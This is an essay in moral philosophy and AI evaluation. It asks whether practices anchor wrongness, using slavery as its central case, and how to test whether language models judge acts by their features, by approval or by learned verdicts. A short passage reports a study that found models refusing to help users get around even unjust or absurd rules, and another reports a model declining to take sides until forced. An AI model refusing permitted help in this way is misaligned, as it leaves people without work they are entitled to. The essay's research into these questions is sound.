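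### Slavery in a society that approves of it

Suppose that in some past society people owned slaves and almost everybody approved, including many of the slaves. Our own practices condemn slavery. We can ask whether slavery was wrong in that society. We can also ask whether it would be wrong if our practices approved of it too, but it treated people in exactly the same way.

| View | Was slavery wrong there? | Would it be wrong if we approved too? |
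|---|---|---|
| Nothing makes moral principles hold, or the nature of wrongness does | Yes | Yes |
| Moral laws help to explain why acts are wrong, and do not depend on approval | Yes | Yes |
| The local society's disapproval is among the grounds | No | No |
| Our own disapproval is among the grounds | Yes | No |
| Practices anchor wrongness, and Universality holds | Yes | Yes |
| Practices anchor wrongness, and the anchors have to be present | No | No |
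| Practices only fix what "wrong" refers to | Yes | Yes |

If our own disapproval is among the grounds of slavery's wrongness, we can condemn past slave owners, but slavery would become acceptable if we changed our minds. People usually have this result in mind when they object that morality cannot depend on what we think.

Morton's discussion of adultery illustrates anchoring without Universality. He imagines that one person's endorsement of utilitarianism makes it true, and that an affair is wrong because it fails to maximise happiness. If that person had not endorsed utilitarianism, or any other principle that condemned the affair, the affair would not have been wrong. Morton takes this to support the claim that moral facts inherit their dependence on minds from moral principles. Someone who accepts Universality can agree that the principle depends on the endorsement, but deny that the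 affair would have been acceptable without that endorsement.

The most surprising verdicts in the table are those for anchoring with Universality, which are the same as a realist's. They follow in four steps:

1. Our practices anchor a condition on which owning a person is enough to make an act wrong.
2. In another possible world, people own slaves and everybody approves, including us.
3. By Universality, an act in that world can be wrong by meeting our condition, even though our practices do not exist there. The practices that do exist there are not substitutes, because they set a different condition.
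4. Owning slaves in that world meets our condition, so it is wrong there.

The past society is an easier case, because it belongs to the same world as our practices. Our condition only has to apply to other times, as the condition for being a war criminal applies to Genghis Khan.

If this is right, the claim that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it does not refute the view that practices anchor wrongness, because people who combine that view with Universality should also accept the claim. This inference assumes that Universality, which Epstein states for social facts, also holds for wrongness.

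The inference also assumes that our condition does not include local approval. The condition for an insulting gesture plausibly does include local custom, so showing someone the sole of your shoe is harmless where nobody minds. Slavery seems different, because what it does to people does not depend on whether their neighbours approve.

A realist might also think our practices are mistaken, for example about how farmers may treat animals. The two views would then imply different verdicts about what happens on farms, even though they imply the same verdict about slavery. So they imply the same verdicts about other societies only where our practices anchor the condition the realist accepts.

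Universality seems to fit the way we talk about the past better for wrongness than for war crimes. Hawley's historians may think it anachronistic to call Caligula a war criminal, but calling his cruelty wrong does not sound anachronistic. A realist can explain this just as well, though, since on the realist view cruelty can be wrong without any practices making it so.

To distinguish the two views, we have to ask whether there is more to get right about wrongness than the condition people's practices set up. Suppose everybody had always approved of slavery and had a different condition for what they called "wrong". A realist says that they would have been mistaken about wrongness. On the anchoring view, their practices would have set up a different category, and they could have been right about it. Our intuitions about slavery do not help much here, because we use our own condition when we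 judge the imagined world. Similarly, we may find it hard to imagine that it is fine for the boys to torment the dog, but this may be only because we keep applying our own condition.

A better objection is that the anchoring view makes our condition seem arbitrary. Arbitrariness is harmless in the case of currency, where Britain uses pounds and America uses dollars. But if slave owners had their own moral category and applied it correctly, it is unclear why they should have cared about ours. Although we can still say that they did wrong, it is harder to say that they overlooked a reason to stop.

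Reformers raise another problem. In 1787 twelve men founded a society in London to abolish the slave trade, which was legal and widely accepted. If the practices of the time anchored wrongness, whether these men were mistaken in calling the trade wrong depends on which practices were the anchors. If the anchors were people's opinions about the trade, the reformers were probably mistaken. But if they were broader practices, such as condemning kidnapping and cruelty, the trade may already have met the condition for being wrong. Its defenders would then have misunderstood their own morality, much as lawyers can misunderstand the customs that make up part of their law.

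This second answer needs a reason to count some attitudes and practices but not others. Enoch's *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* similarly points out that defenders of theories on which moral facts consist in facts about our responses rarely count all our actual responses, and instead give some a special status. If our reason for choosing the practices that condemn slavery is that slavery is wrong, we are relying on a moral standard that the practices were supposed to explain.

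### How hard it is to change what is wrong

So far, realism has meant that moral principles do not depend on us at all. In *Social kind realism as relative frame manipulability*, Karagiannopoulos and Stamatiadis-Bréhier (2024) propose treating realism as a matter of degree. They count a social kind as real if it exists and its frame principle is impossible or relatively difficult for people to change.

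They borrow an example from the philosopher Tuomas Tahko, who imagines giving people beer in return for certain rocks from a beach in Cornwall. Tahko decides which rocks count as "C-rocks" and could change that just by changing his mind, so C-rocks are not real in this sense. Money is harder to change. Javier Milei had to win an election before he could even try to replace Argentina's peso with the US dollar, and the plan then needed a lot of legislation. The element roentgenium exists only when people make it, but nobody can change the laws of chemistry that determine what it is.

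Their proposal concerns social kinds, but we can apply the same measure to wrongness. If moral principles hold necessarily, nobody can change them, and wrongness is at least as real as roentgenium. If one person's endorsement makes them hold, as in Morton's example, wrongness is more like the C-rocks. If the practices of a whole society anchor them, wrongness is closer to money, though perhaps harder to change, because a parliament can't make cruelty acceptable by voting.

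The measure also depends on who is trying to make the change. A government can influence prices more easily than a shopper can, so Karagiannopoulos and Stamatiadis-Bréhier allow a kind to be more real for some groups than for others. They think this is useful in politics, because a movement needs to know what it can change. If the measure applied to wrongness, wrongness might be less real for a dictator who controlled every school and newspaper than for a prisoner. That could accurately describe their power over moral practices, but it would leave open whether slavery would become acceptable if the dictator persuaded everyone to approve of it.

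Another problem with the proposal is that it measures how hard a moral condition is to change, while moral realists usually care about whether the condition is independent of us. Suppose evolution has given humans such a strong reaction against cruelty that no propaganda could remove it, and that this reaction anchors the condition for wrongness. Nobody could change the condition, so wrongness would count as real under the proposal. But the condition would still depend on human psychology, and creatures with different reactions would have a different one.

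Karagiannopoulos and Stamatiadis-Bréhier also have an account of how one kind can survive a change in its conditions. Gold and cryptocurrency meet different conditions, but both can be money if they do the job of money. We could likewise say that two societies have different versions of wrongness, and that both count as wrongness because they do the same job of guiding behaviour and blame. This would help with Moral Twin Earth, since both societies would be talking about a kind of wrongness. But slavery would be wrong by one version and not by the other, and we could not use the job they share to decide which society to side with.

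Finally, they reject Universality, partly because they think it leaves mysterious why the same kind has different conditions in different worlds. Epstein can reply that different anchors set up different kinds. But they have to explain why it seems right to call Genghis Khan a war criminal if no anchors for that category existed in his time. They suggest that we are responding to the moral abhorrence of what he did. On this explanation, it can be false that he was a war criminal but true that he acted wrongly, because moral truths hold in every possible world.

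Someone who thinks that practices anchor wrongness can use this explanation only if they accept something like Universality for wrongness. Otherwise, in a world without the right practices, Khan's massacre would have been neither a war crime nor wrong. Karagiannopoulos and Stamatiadis-Bréhier mention another possibility, that evolution or society has made us inclined to believe such moral claims even though they are false. Universality is harder to reject for wrongness than for war crimes. We can deny that Khan was a war criminal and still condemn the massacre, but if we also deny that it was wrong, it is hard to see how we could condemn it.

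## Testing a model by changing the case it judges

A language model trained on human text will almost certainly condemn the boys who throw stones at a tied-up dog. It could have learned this in at least three ways. On the *features hypothesis*, the model recognises what makes acts wrong, which in this case includes the pain the stones cause the dog and the fact that the boys throw them for fun. On the *approval hypothesis*, it has learned what people approve of and judges the boys by that. On the *verdict hypothesis*, it has learned only which verdicts people write. Words like "stones", "dog" and "for fun" usually appear near words like "cruel", and the model reproduces the pattern.

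All three hypotheses predict the same verdict on the boys, so we have to change the case. We could change only the act, by having the boys throw the dog a ball instead, or only the practice, by having them throw the same stones in a society where everybody approves.

| Hypothesis | Only the act changes | Only the society's practice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The verdict changes if the features that matter do. | The verdict stays the same, unless the practice is part of what makes the act wrong. |
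| Approval | The verdict changes only if people approve of one act and not the other. | The verdict changes. |
| Verdicts | The verdict changes if people usually write a different verdict about the new wording. | It depends on what people usually write about such societies. |

Most people approve of throwing a ball for a dog and disapprove of stoning it, so changing the act usually also changes whether people approve of it. To separate the features hypothesis from the approval hypothesis, the prompt has to describe a society where people approve of both acts.

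It also matters whether the model has learned to judge by the approval of the people in the story or by that of people like those who wrote its training text. If it judged by the writers' approval, it would condemn the boys wherever they lived, just as we condemned past slave owners on the basis of our own disapproval in the table on slavery. To test for this, we would have to stipulate that everybody approves, including us.

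### Whether the teacher could allow it

Psychologists ran tests of this kind on children long before language models existed. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg thought that young children treat all rules alike, as whatever adults impose and enforce. Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel doubted this. From the 1970s, Turiel and his colleagues asked children about familiar misdeeds, such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school. They asked whether the act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, and whether it would be wrong at another school or time.

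According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the early results overwhelmingly supported Turiel. Most children had begun to treat moral and conventional misdeeds differently by age four. They typically thought that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine with the teacher's permission. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than 100 studies of preschoolers in this tradition.

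The question about the teacher changes the practice and keeps the act the same, as a test for a model should. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) asked 30 four-year-olds this question, but only about acts the children had already called bad. A test for a model needs the same precaution, because permission cannot excuse an act the model never condemned. The study also found that some misdeeds are hard to classify. The children rated unfair acts, such as taking more chalk than another child, about as bad as conventional misdeeds and less bad than hitting or hair-pulling.

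### Adults and worse misdeeds

Turiel's examples of harm came from the schoolyard. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) asked 1,635 adults about a wider range of harms in an online survey. Each read two versions of one case and said whether the act was OK in each version. In one case, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy who has been hitting other children. In another, a sergeant physically abuses elite trainees during a mock interrogation.

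| Act | OK when authorities allow it | OK when they forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Permission made a large difference, although all of these acts hurt somebody. Kelly and colleagues concluded that many people do not treat the wrongness of harm as independent of authority.

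These figures have another possible explanation. When the law and the principal forbid spanking, a teacher who spanks a pupil also breaks the law and disobeys the principal. This gives people an additional reason to object, so they may do so without thinking that a ban is what makes hurting a child wrong. The explanation works less well for the 44% who accepted the spanking once the authorities allowed it, since they apparently did not think the pain alone made it wrong. Other researchers have challenged the study's methods, and *On the Morality of Harm*, by Stich, Fessler and Kelly, replies to one group of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats it as an open question whether Turiel's questions pick out a real psychological kind.

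Yes-or-no answers may also miss smaller changes in judgment. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) asked 237 adults, from Fijian villagers to Californians, to rate acts including rape, wife-beating and theft on a five-point scale. In all seven societies, people rated such acts as less bad if they had happened long ago or far away. In four of the societies, people also rated them as less bad if an authority had said they were "not bad". *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* reports the same pattern in Seoul and Los Angeles.

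Given these results, a model that reproduced human verdicts perfectly would sometimes change its verdict when only the practice changed. So a model that does this may have learned human morality quite accurately, including the parts that a moral philosopher would want to correct.

### From predicting verdicts to changing the case

Early work on morality in language models mostly tested how well they predicted human verdicts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known example, Delphi, which researchers trained on 1.75 million moral judgements, mostly from educated Americans. But testing how well a model predicts verdicts cannot distinguish between our three hypotheses. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and Hendy (2026) draw a comparison with a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would make the mistakes people usually make, such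 as assuming that division always makes numbers smaller.

Researchers in other areas had already begun to change the task instead. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models unfamiliar versions of familiar problems, such as addition in base nine, where 5 + 4 is written "10". The models did much worse in base nine than in base ten. They had learned something about addition, but part of their success in base ten depended on having seen ordinary sums so often.

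The nearest moral counterpart would be to ask a model Turiel's questions. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), one of the studies that come close, used misdeeds that were half moral and half conventional. The model's answers were better than people's, by a wider margin on the moral half. But the study measured the quality of the answers and left open whether a language model could distinguish moral from conventional misdeeds at all.

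*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared ratings of short descriptions of misdeeds. Models from most companies rated breaches of mere social norms at about zero on average, and rated failures of care and fairness more severely than people do. These models therefore separate the two kinds of misdeed by seriousness, as the children in Turiel's studies did. The ratings don't show whether the models would also judge that a teacher could permit a breach of a social norm but not a failure of care or fairness.

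Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested 14 fairly small models on 227 pairs of phrases. In each pair, one version was better than the other by a standard such as morality, etiquette, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. When the researchers asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models favoured the same standard as human annotators 81 to 92% of the time. But the internal components that shifted a moral answer had about as much influence on answers about rude remarks and risky shortcuts. So these models can distinguish the standards but seem to apply them all in much the same way. The pairs varied what somebody did, not what an authority allowed, so we do not know whether permission would have changed the verdicts.

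### What models do when the stated custom changes

Most studies that change the practice while keeping the act the same are about custom. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built 9,261 situations from descriptions of norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. Indonesians generally do not open gifts straight away, so the host should put it aside. In another version, the prompt falsely states that the custom is to open gifts immediately.

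The researchers tested three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. Given only the country, the models gave advice that fitted the real custom in 58%, 63% and 75% of cases, respectively. When the researchers added the false custom, these rates fell to 18%, 16% and 43%. When the models had to choose between two options, they more often picked the one that fitted the false custom.

These failures are mistakes about Indonesian custom, not about how custom bears on manners. If Indonesians did open presents immediately, the host could reasonably do so too. The result therefore fits the features hypothesis as well as the approval hypothesis, because local custom is one of the grounds of what counts as rude.

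In the same study, when a true custom went against the advice the models would otherwise have given, they followed the custom in 61 to 67% of cases if the prompt named no country, and in 88 to 92% if it named one. These figures exclude the English-speaking countries, whose customs the models assume by default. A moral test set in an unnamed society may therefore make a model look less deferential to custom than it is.

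But if the prompt names a real country, the model can rely on what it has read about that country. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) avoids this with invented norms. It takes 15 norms from five cultures, removes any mention of the culture and reverses part of each one, so that "Pay respect to seniors in all situations" becomes a rule about paying respect to children.

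But reversing a norm can change more than the practice. In another of the norms, customers show gratitude, often by tipping. In the reversed version, they "aim to express dissatisfaction", again often by tipping. This changes both what a tip means in that society and what the customer is trying to do. As with the boys and the dog, a person's aim can be part of what makes an act wrong, so reversing a norm like this one changes the act as well as the practice.

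A model's verdict can also change when the act and the stated practice stay the same. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) presented the same cases in nine languages. In ambiguous cases about officials who prey on the public, prompts in Danish and Japanese produced harsher ratings than prompts in Hindi and Bengali. The verdict hypothesis explains this easily, since people write different things in different languages, but the approval hypothesis can too, if the model infers from the language which society the case is set in.

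### Changes to the act

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, kept the moral rule the same and changed the circumstances. In one of their 302 dilemmas, the only way to save hostages is to kill the kidnappers' leader. The researchers might make the benefit of killing him more explicit, describe the hostages' terror, or make the hostages the reader's own family. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

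In a survey of 132 people, changing the details of a case shifted judgments about as much as it did for the models. But people responded most to whether the victims were family, while most models responded most to explicit benefits. This is some evidence against a simple version of the verdict hypothesis, under which a model would copy people's reactions to such details along with their verdicts. The evidence is weak because the survey covered only 20 dilemmas and people's writing may differ from their survey answers.

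The study also shows that counting changed verdicts can miss a model's response to a change in the case. If the model's chance of choosing to kill the leader rises from 20% to 30%, its usual verdict stays the same, so it is better to record the probabilities as well.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A researcher writes 200 pairs of short cases about a woman called Ilse and asks three models, A, B and C, whether she acts wrongly in each case. A verdict flips if a model calls her act wrong in one case of a pair but not in the other.

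In 100 pairs, only the act changes, and the people in Ilse's town approve of both acts. Sixty of these pairs use familiar wording. For example, Ilse either hurts an old man for fun or helps him. In the other 40, no single word reveals the verdict. For example, Ilse either puts out her foot or draws it back as the old man reaches the top stair.

In the remaining 100 pairs, only the practice changes. In 60, Ilse trips the old man in a town that either condemns or approves of this. In the other 40, the practice ought to matter, as when Ilse drives on the left in a country where everybody else drives either on the left or on the right.

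| Pairs whose verdicts flip | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act changes, familiar wording (60 pairs) | 54 (90%) | 6 (10%) | 54 (90%) |
| Act changes, unfamiliar wording (40 pairs) | 34 (85%) | 4 (10%) | 12 (30%) |
| Practice changes, harm stays the same (60 pairs) | 3 (5%) | 51 (85%) | 9 (15%) |
| Practice changes and ought to matter (40 pairs) | 36 (90%) | 36 (90%) | 16 (40%) |

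Model A fits the features hypothesis. Its judgments change with what Ilse does to the old man and barely change with what the town thinks, but it does classify driving on the left as dangerous where others drive on the right. Model B fits the approval hypothesis. Model C does as well as Model A on familiar wording but much worse on unfamiliar wording, which suggests that it has learned verdicts.

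The test includes driving cases because a model that ignored every practice would also be making a mistake. The researcher has to keep these cases separate from the others. If the researcher pooled all 100 pairs in which the practice changes, Model A would flip in 39 and Model C in 25. This would make Model A look more deferential to local opinion than Model C, even though it was only responding to which side people drive on.

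The researcher also asks separately whether most people there approve of what Ilse does. Models A and B answer correctly in nearly all of the pairs where the practice changes, but Model C does so in only about half. Model C's steady verdicts on the old man may therefore show only that it did not process the prompt's description of the town. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) similarly asks three separate questions about somebody who could report another person's wrongdoing: "Is it right to report?", "Do people report?" and "Do you report?"

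The question about approval should be easy for models. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that models predict such norms better than individual people do. But a model can predict what people approve of without judging by it, as Model A does.

Some flips are noise. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the researchers repeated the same question, the models' verdicts changed in 4 to 13% of cases. By that standard, Model A's three flips out of 60 are noise. The difference between Model A's three flips and Model C's nine could easily be chance too, so the evidence that distinguishes these two models comes from the unfamiliar wording.

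It is also hard to write a pair in which only the practice changes. Suppose Ilse took the old man's coat instead. In a town where everybody freely takes coats, the coat might not belong to him, because practices help determine who owns what. It would then be reasonable for the model to change its judgment.

Turiel and his critics had a similar dispute about harm. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues found that Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar thought it seriously wrong for a man to eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel replied that these Hindus believed it would keep the father's soul from salvation, so in their view it did harm somebody. In a study by Edward Royzman and colleagues, 71% of participants thought a dinner guest who spat in his own water glass had affected the other guests badly. If practices change what upsets people, they change how much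 harm an act does. The researcher should therefore specify that the old man falls just as hard in both towns and minds it just as much.

### How the answers can mislead

Many essays say that slavery was wrong even where everybody approved of it, so a model that had memorised the philosophy could repeat this about slavery, or about Ilse, without having learned which features make acts wrong. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues classified more than 600 answers to classic moral dilemmas by Kohlberg's stages of moral development. All 13 of their models, whatever their size, mostly used the language of the highest stages, which appeal to general principles. Most human adults reason at a lower stage. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that such high-stage performance gets considerably worse when researchers change the language or the prompt, which would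 be odd if the models were applying the principles they mention.

Unfamiliar cases help with this problem. When Kilov and Hendy hid the morally important features of new cases among irrelevant details, several models were worse than people at finding them. In our example, a model that had only memorised the point about approval would probably still condemn Ilse in both towns, but it might not notice that putting out a foot at the top of the stairs matters morally.

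Models also react to wording. Liga and colleagues looked for patterns of internal activity that distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones, and most of the patterns they found responded to the word "morally" rather than to the prompt's content. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, small edits to a dilemma changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the noise, but retelling it from another point of view changed 24.3%. Changing the instructions mattered even more. Two versions that both asked for a fixed set of verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. The four models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so current models may be more consistent. Still, a researcher should write each of Ilse's cases in several ways before attributing a changed verdict to the town's practice, because the model may be reacting to a word like "custom" instead.

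The word "wrong" is ambiguous here. If the prompt describes a town where everybody approves of tripping old people and then asks "Is it wrong there?", the question could reasonably mean "Do people there think it wrong?" Anthropologists would call that an emic question, and the right answer to it is "no". This reading may explain all 51 of the pairs where Model B's answer flipped. The researcher could check by asking, "People in this town approve of what Ilse did. Are they making a moral mistake?" If Model B answers yes, it does not judge by local approval.

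A model may also refuse to do something without judging it wrong. *Blind Refusal* (2026) covers 1,290 cases in which a user wants help to get round a rule. Some of the rules come from authorities with no right to make them, such as a body that seized power or exceeded its jurisdiction. According to the paper's subtitle, language models refuse to help users evade even unjust and absurd rules. They might treat any rule as making disobedience wrong, as the approval hypothesis would suggest. But their developers may have trained them to be cautious about helping people break rules, so a refusal should not count as a moral verdict.

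### What a prompt leaves in place

A researcher who dealt with all of these problems could use the flips to tell whether a model treats a society's practices as grounds. Model B does so even when the practice doesn't change the harm, while Model A does so only when the practice affects something else that matters, such as whether Ilse is about to hit another car.

Neither result shows whether practices anchor the model's category of wrongness. In every pair, the researcher changes the context of obtaining (the town and what happens in it). The model applies the same condition for wrongness to both cases, because it learned that condition before it saw either.

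Suppose the practices of the people who wrote Model A's training text anchored its condition for wrongness. If Universality holds for wrongness, Ilse meets that condition in every town where she trips the old man for fun, whatever the people there approve of. Suppose instead that nothing anchors the condition, and Model A has learned a moral principle that would hold whatever anybody did. Ilse's act is still wrong in every town, so the two suppositions predict the same answers, as the corresponding views did about slavery.

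A prompt can tell a model to use the word "wrong" differently, but this doesn't change the anchors of the original category. Suppose we tell the model to call an act "wrong" only if the elders of Ilse's town have forbidden it. A capable model would probably follow the instruction, just as a judge can apply foreign law. But it would then be using a different category under the same word, and we would learn nothing about what set the conditions for the original one.

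We could also ask the model whether cruelty would have been wrong if human practices had always been different. Its answer might summarize the philosophical literature well, but its opinion about what anchors wrongness is poor evidence about where its own category came from. Similarly, a person can use a dollar correctly while having a false theory of what makes it money. To test where the model's category came from, we would have to change the practices recorded in the text it learns from.

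## Testing a model by changing its training or looking inside it

To change those practices, a researcher could train two models of the same design, one on the writing of a society that condemns slavery and the other on the writing of a society that approves of it, and then describe the same slave owner to both. The act would be the same, but each model would have learned its condition for wrongness from different people. This comes closest to changing the context of anchoring while keeping the context of obtaining the same.

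The likeness is imperfect. A child who grows up in America instead of Britain learns to recognise dollars instead of pounds, but where the child grows up doesn't change what anchors either currency. Similarly, new training text changes which category a model learns, but it doesn't change what anchors our own category of wrongness, if anything does.

Text contains evidence about what acts are like, as well as records of practices. A newspaper in a slave-owning society might report that slaves are content and feel little pain. A model trained on that newspaper could learn our condition for wrongness exactly and still approve of slavery, because it had learned false things about slaves. Writers also take part in the practices they describe, just as the wedding guests in Naples took part by dancing. An editor who denounces a thief reports a theft and also adds a little to the practice of condemning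 theft.

### Models trained on old text

In *ProgressGym*, an early attempt, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and made two models for each century. They tested the models' values with 5,104 questions, many of them about which moral rule to follow when two conflict. But they made each model by further training Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, on text from one century. The "sixteenth-century" models had therefore probably already been trained on modern condemnations of slavery. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models had "limited ability" to reflect historical trends in values.

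Researchers have since trained models on old text alone. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from English texts published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained the smaller TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from texts dated 1700 to 1913. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, claim that such models, including their own Ranke-4B, reproduce a period's moral judgements more reliably than modern models given a suitable prompt, but their article gives no figures for this.

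In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared Talkie with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by turning old survey questions into unfinished sentences. One, based on a question from 1936, was about a married woman who takes a paying job when her husband can already support the household. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve topics, which included contraception, spanking, euthanasia and marriage between people of different races. The researchers deliberately chose contested topics, and drew four of the twelve from a list of questions on which public opinion had moved furthest, so the result doesn't mean that the models would disagree about most moral questions.

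Talkie's verdict matched the majority view in the oldest available survey on five of the eight topics from Gallup polls. Those polls date from 1936 to 1969, later than Talkie's training text, and five out of eight is not much better than chance. We therefore can't assume Talkie's answers are what people in 1930 would have said.

Talkie's reasons are more revealing than its verdicts. Talkie generated the answers that spanking a child who misbehaves is "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", and that marriage between people of different races is unsuccessful because racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage". Both reasons are claims about consequences. Someone who condemns spanking today could accept that a punishment is sometimes justified if it prevents something worse, but deny that spanking does so. The disagreement would then be about whether spanking meets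 a condition, as in the claims labelled G in Mladić's defence, rather than what the condition is. But the researchers obtained the verdict first and asked for the reason in a separate prompt, so the reason may not have influenced the verdict.

Polish models show the same mixture of false description and hostile judgement. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) covers models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase for "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with a stock figure of antisemitic writing, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger model invented population statistics. A neutral news opening produced only a birth notice. The tavern-keeper stereotype makes a false claim about what Jews did and also condemns them, so a model trained on such text could learn both the claim and the judgement.

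Older meanings of words can also mislead. When Yakura and colleagues tested a sentence about a woman who "ends a pregnancy", Talkie treated it as a sentence about childbirth, so they had to add the word "deliberately". Without that correction, they might have recorded a favourable verdict on childbirth as a favourable verdict on abortion. The difference would have come from meaning-fixing facts and would not have been evidence about morality.

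### How cleanly the training differs

Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a period-trained one only in its cutoff date. GPT-5.5 is more capable than Talkie, and its later training was different. It also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers had to make it choose.

Levine and colleagues built a better comparison, a "modern twin" with the same design as Talkie and the same amount of computation, but trained on web text. They used the twin to compare language, arithmetic and general knowledge. Giving both models the moral questions would be an obvious next step. But the models differ in more than the practices their texts record, because old text has to be scanned, and scanning introduces errors. In one of the team's experiments, a model trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions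 of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. If Talkie misjudges a complicated case, the cause may just be poor reading comprehension.

Later text also gets into the training, so Talkie has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, to rate Talkie's answers during training, and had Claude Opus 4.6 hold practice conversations with it. The ratings were for following instructions, not for morality, but an earlier version of Talkie still wrote in modern-style lists after this stage. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting a training answer only if its words came from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

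A collection of old text can also record conflicting practices from different periods. Talkie's training text covers about a century, during which American law protected slavery and later banned it. *Chronologic* (2026) warns that training on this text does not guarantee that Talkie can tell the periods within it apart. Old text also leaves most people out. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, and few of the people whom slave owners mistreated had a chance to write books. The separate collections of parliamentary debates and Old Bailey trials, which record people accusing and condemning each other, together make up less than 0.5% of the text.

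### Comparisons across languages

Asking one model the same question in several languages is much easier than training a separate model on each language, but it is a weaker test. The same model has learned from all of those languages, and usually from far more English than any other, so its answer in Hindi may differ from that of a model trained only on Hindi.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and found that their verdicts differed substantially between languages. The models generally matched human judgements best in English, even when the judgements originated in Chinese. If each language had given the models access to its speakers' morality, they should have matched those judgements best in Chinese. Their reasoning varied less than their verdicts. In five of six languages they mostly reasoned as utilitarians,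 and the values they associated with a language matched those of its speakers only in some cases. So at least some of the disagreement seems to come from applying the same approach less accurately in some languages, rather than from applying different societies' conditions.

According to *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), most of these comparisons also fail to separate the language of the question from the language in which the model reasons. If a Danish prompt produces a harsher verdict than a Hindi one, either language could be responsible. A researcher could find out which by asking in Danish and having the model reason in Hindi, and then the other way round.

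Mixed training may also blend societies together. In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare, and their answers fell into three broad groups of countries. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that larger models stay close to the overall human average but have more extreme preferences than people do. An average of several societies' verdicts may not match the verdict of any one society.

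### Delphi and the crowd

Unlike these models, Delphi learned directly from people's verdicts. The 2021 version of the work, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, calls the training examples "descriptive judgments". They came from existing datasets labelled by crowdworkers. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that the Delphi team gave no demographic information about its crowdworkers. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises the journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, and reports that Delphi was more robust to small changes of context than models in an earlier study built on the ETHICS dataset.

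Delphi's training on what a crowd approved of does not show that the approval hypothesis is true of it, because a model can learn to predict approval in more than one way. The crowdworkers presumably condemned hitting because it hurts, so Delphi could have matched their verdicts by learning to recognise acts that hurt.

Delphi's answers do not settle what it responds to. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) discusses how Delphi rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. The rating may reflect the number of lives, or it may reflect how people usually talk about such cases. When somebody asked whether they could kill a tyrant, Delphi answered "It's wrong." *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) uses this example to argue that Delphi has data but no reasons. That may be so, but an inability to give reasons is poor evidence about what Delphi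 responds to, since many people can recognise an insult without being able to explain what makes it one.

Researchers could use Delphi for a cleaner experiment than training on old newspapers. They could keep its examples, ask people in another society to judge the same situations, and train a second Delphi on their answers. The two models would differ only in the verdicts they learned from, so false reports about slaves would no longer be a problem. A smaller problem would remain, because people can interpret the same short description differently. For example, "showing a host the sole of your shoe" describes an insult in one country but not in another.

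### Reading a model's internal activity

We can also look inside a single model. As a model processes a prompt, it represents the text at each stage as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that is trained to extract information from these numbers, such as whether the prompt is about morality or manners.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. When a model judges Ilse, a probe of its activity could probably detect that her name is Ilse and not Anna, but we would not expect the name to affect the verdict. A probe could probably also detect the town's approval in Model A's activity, although Model A hardly uses it.

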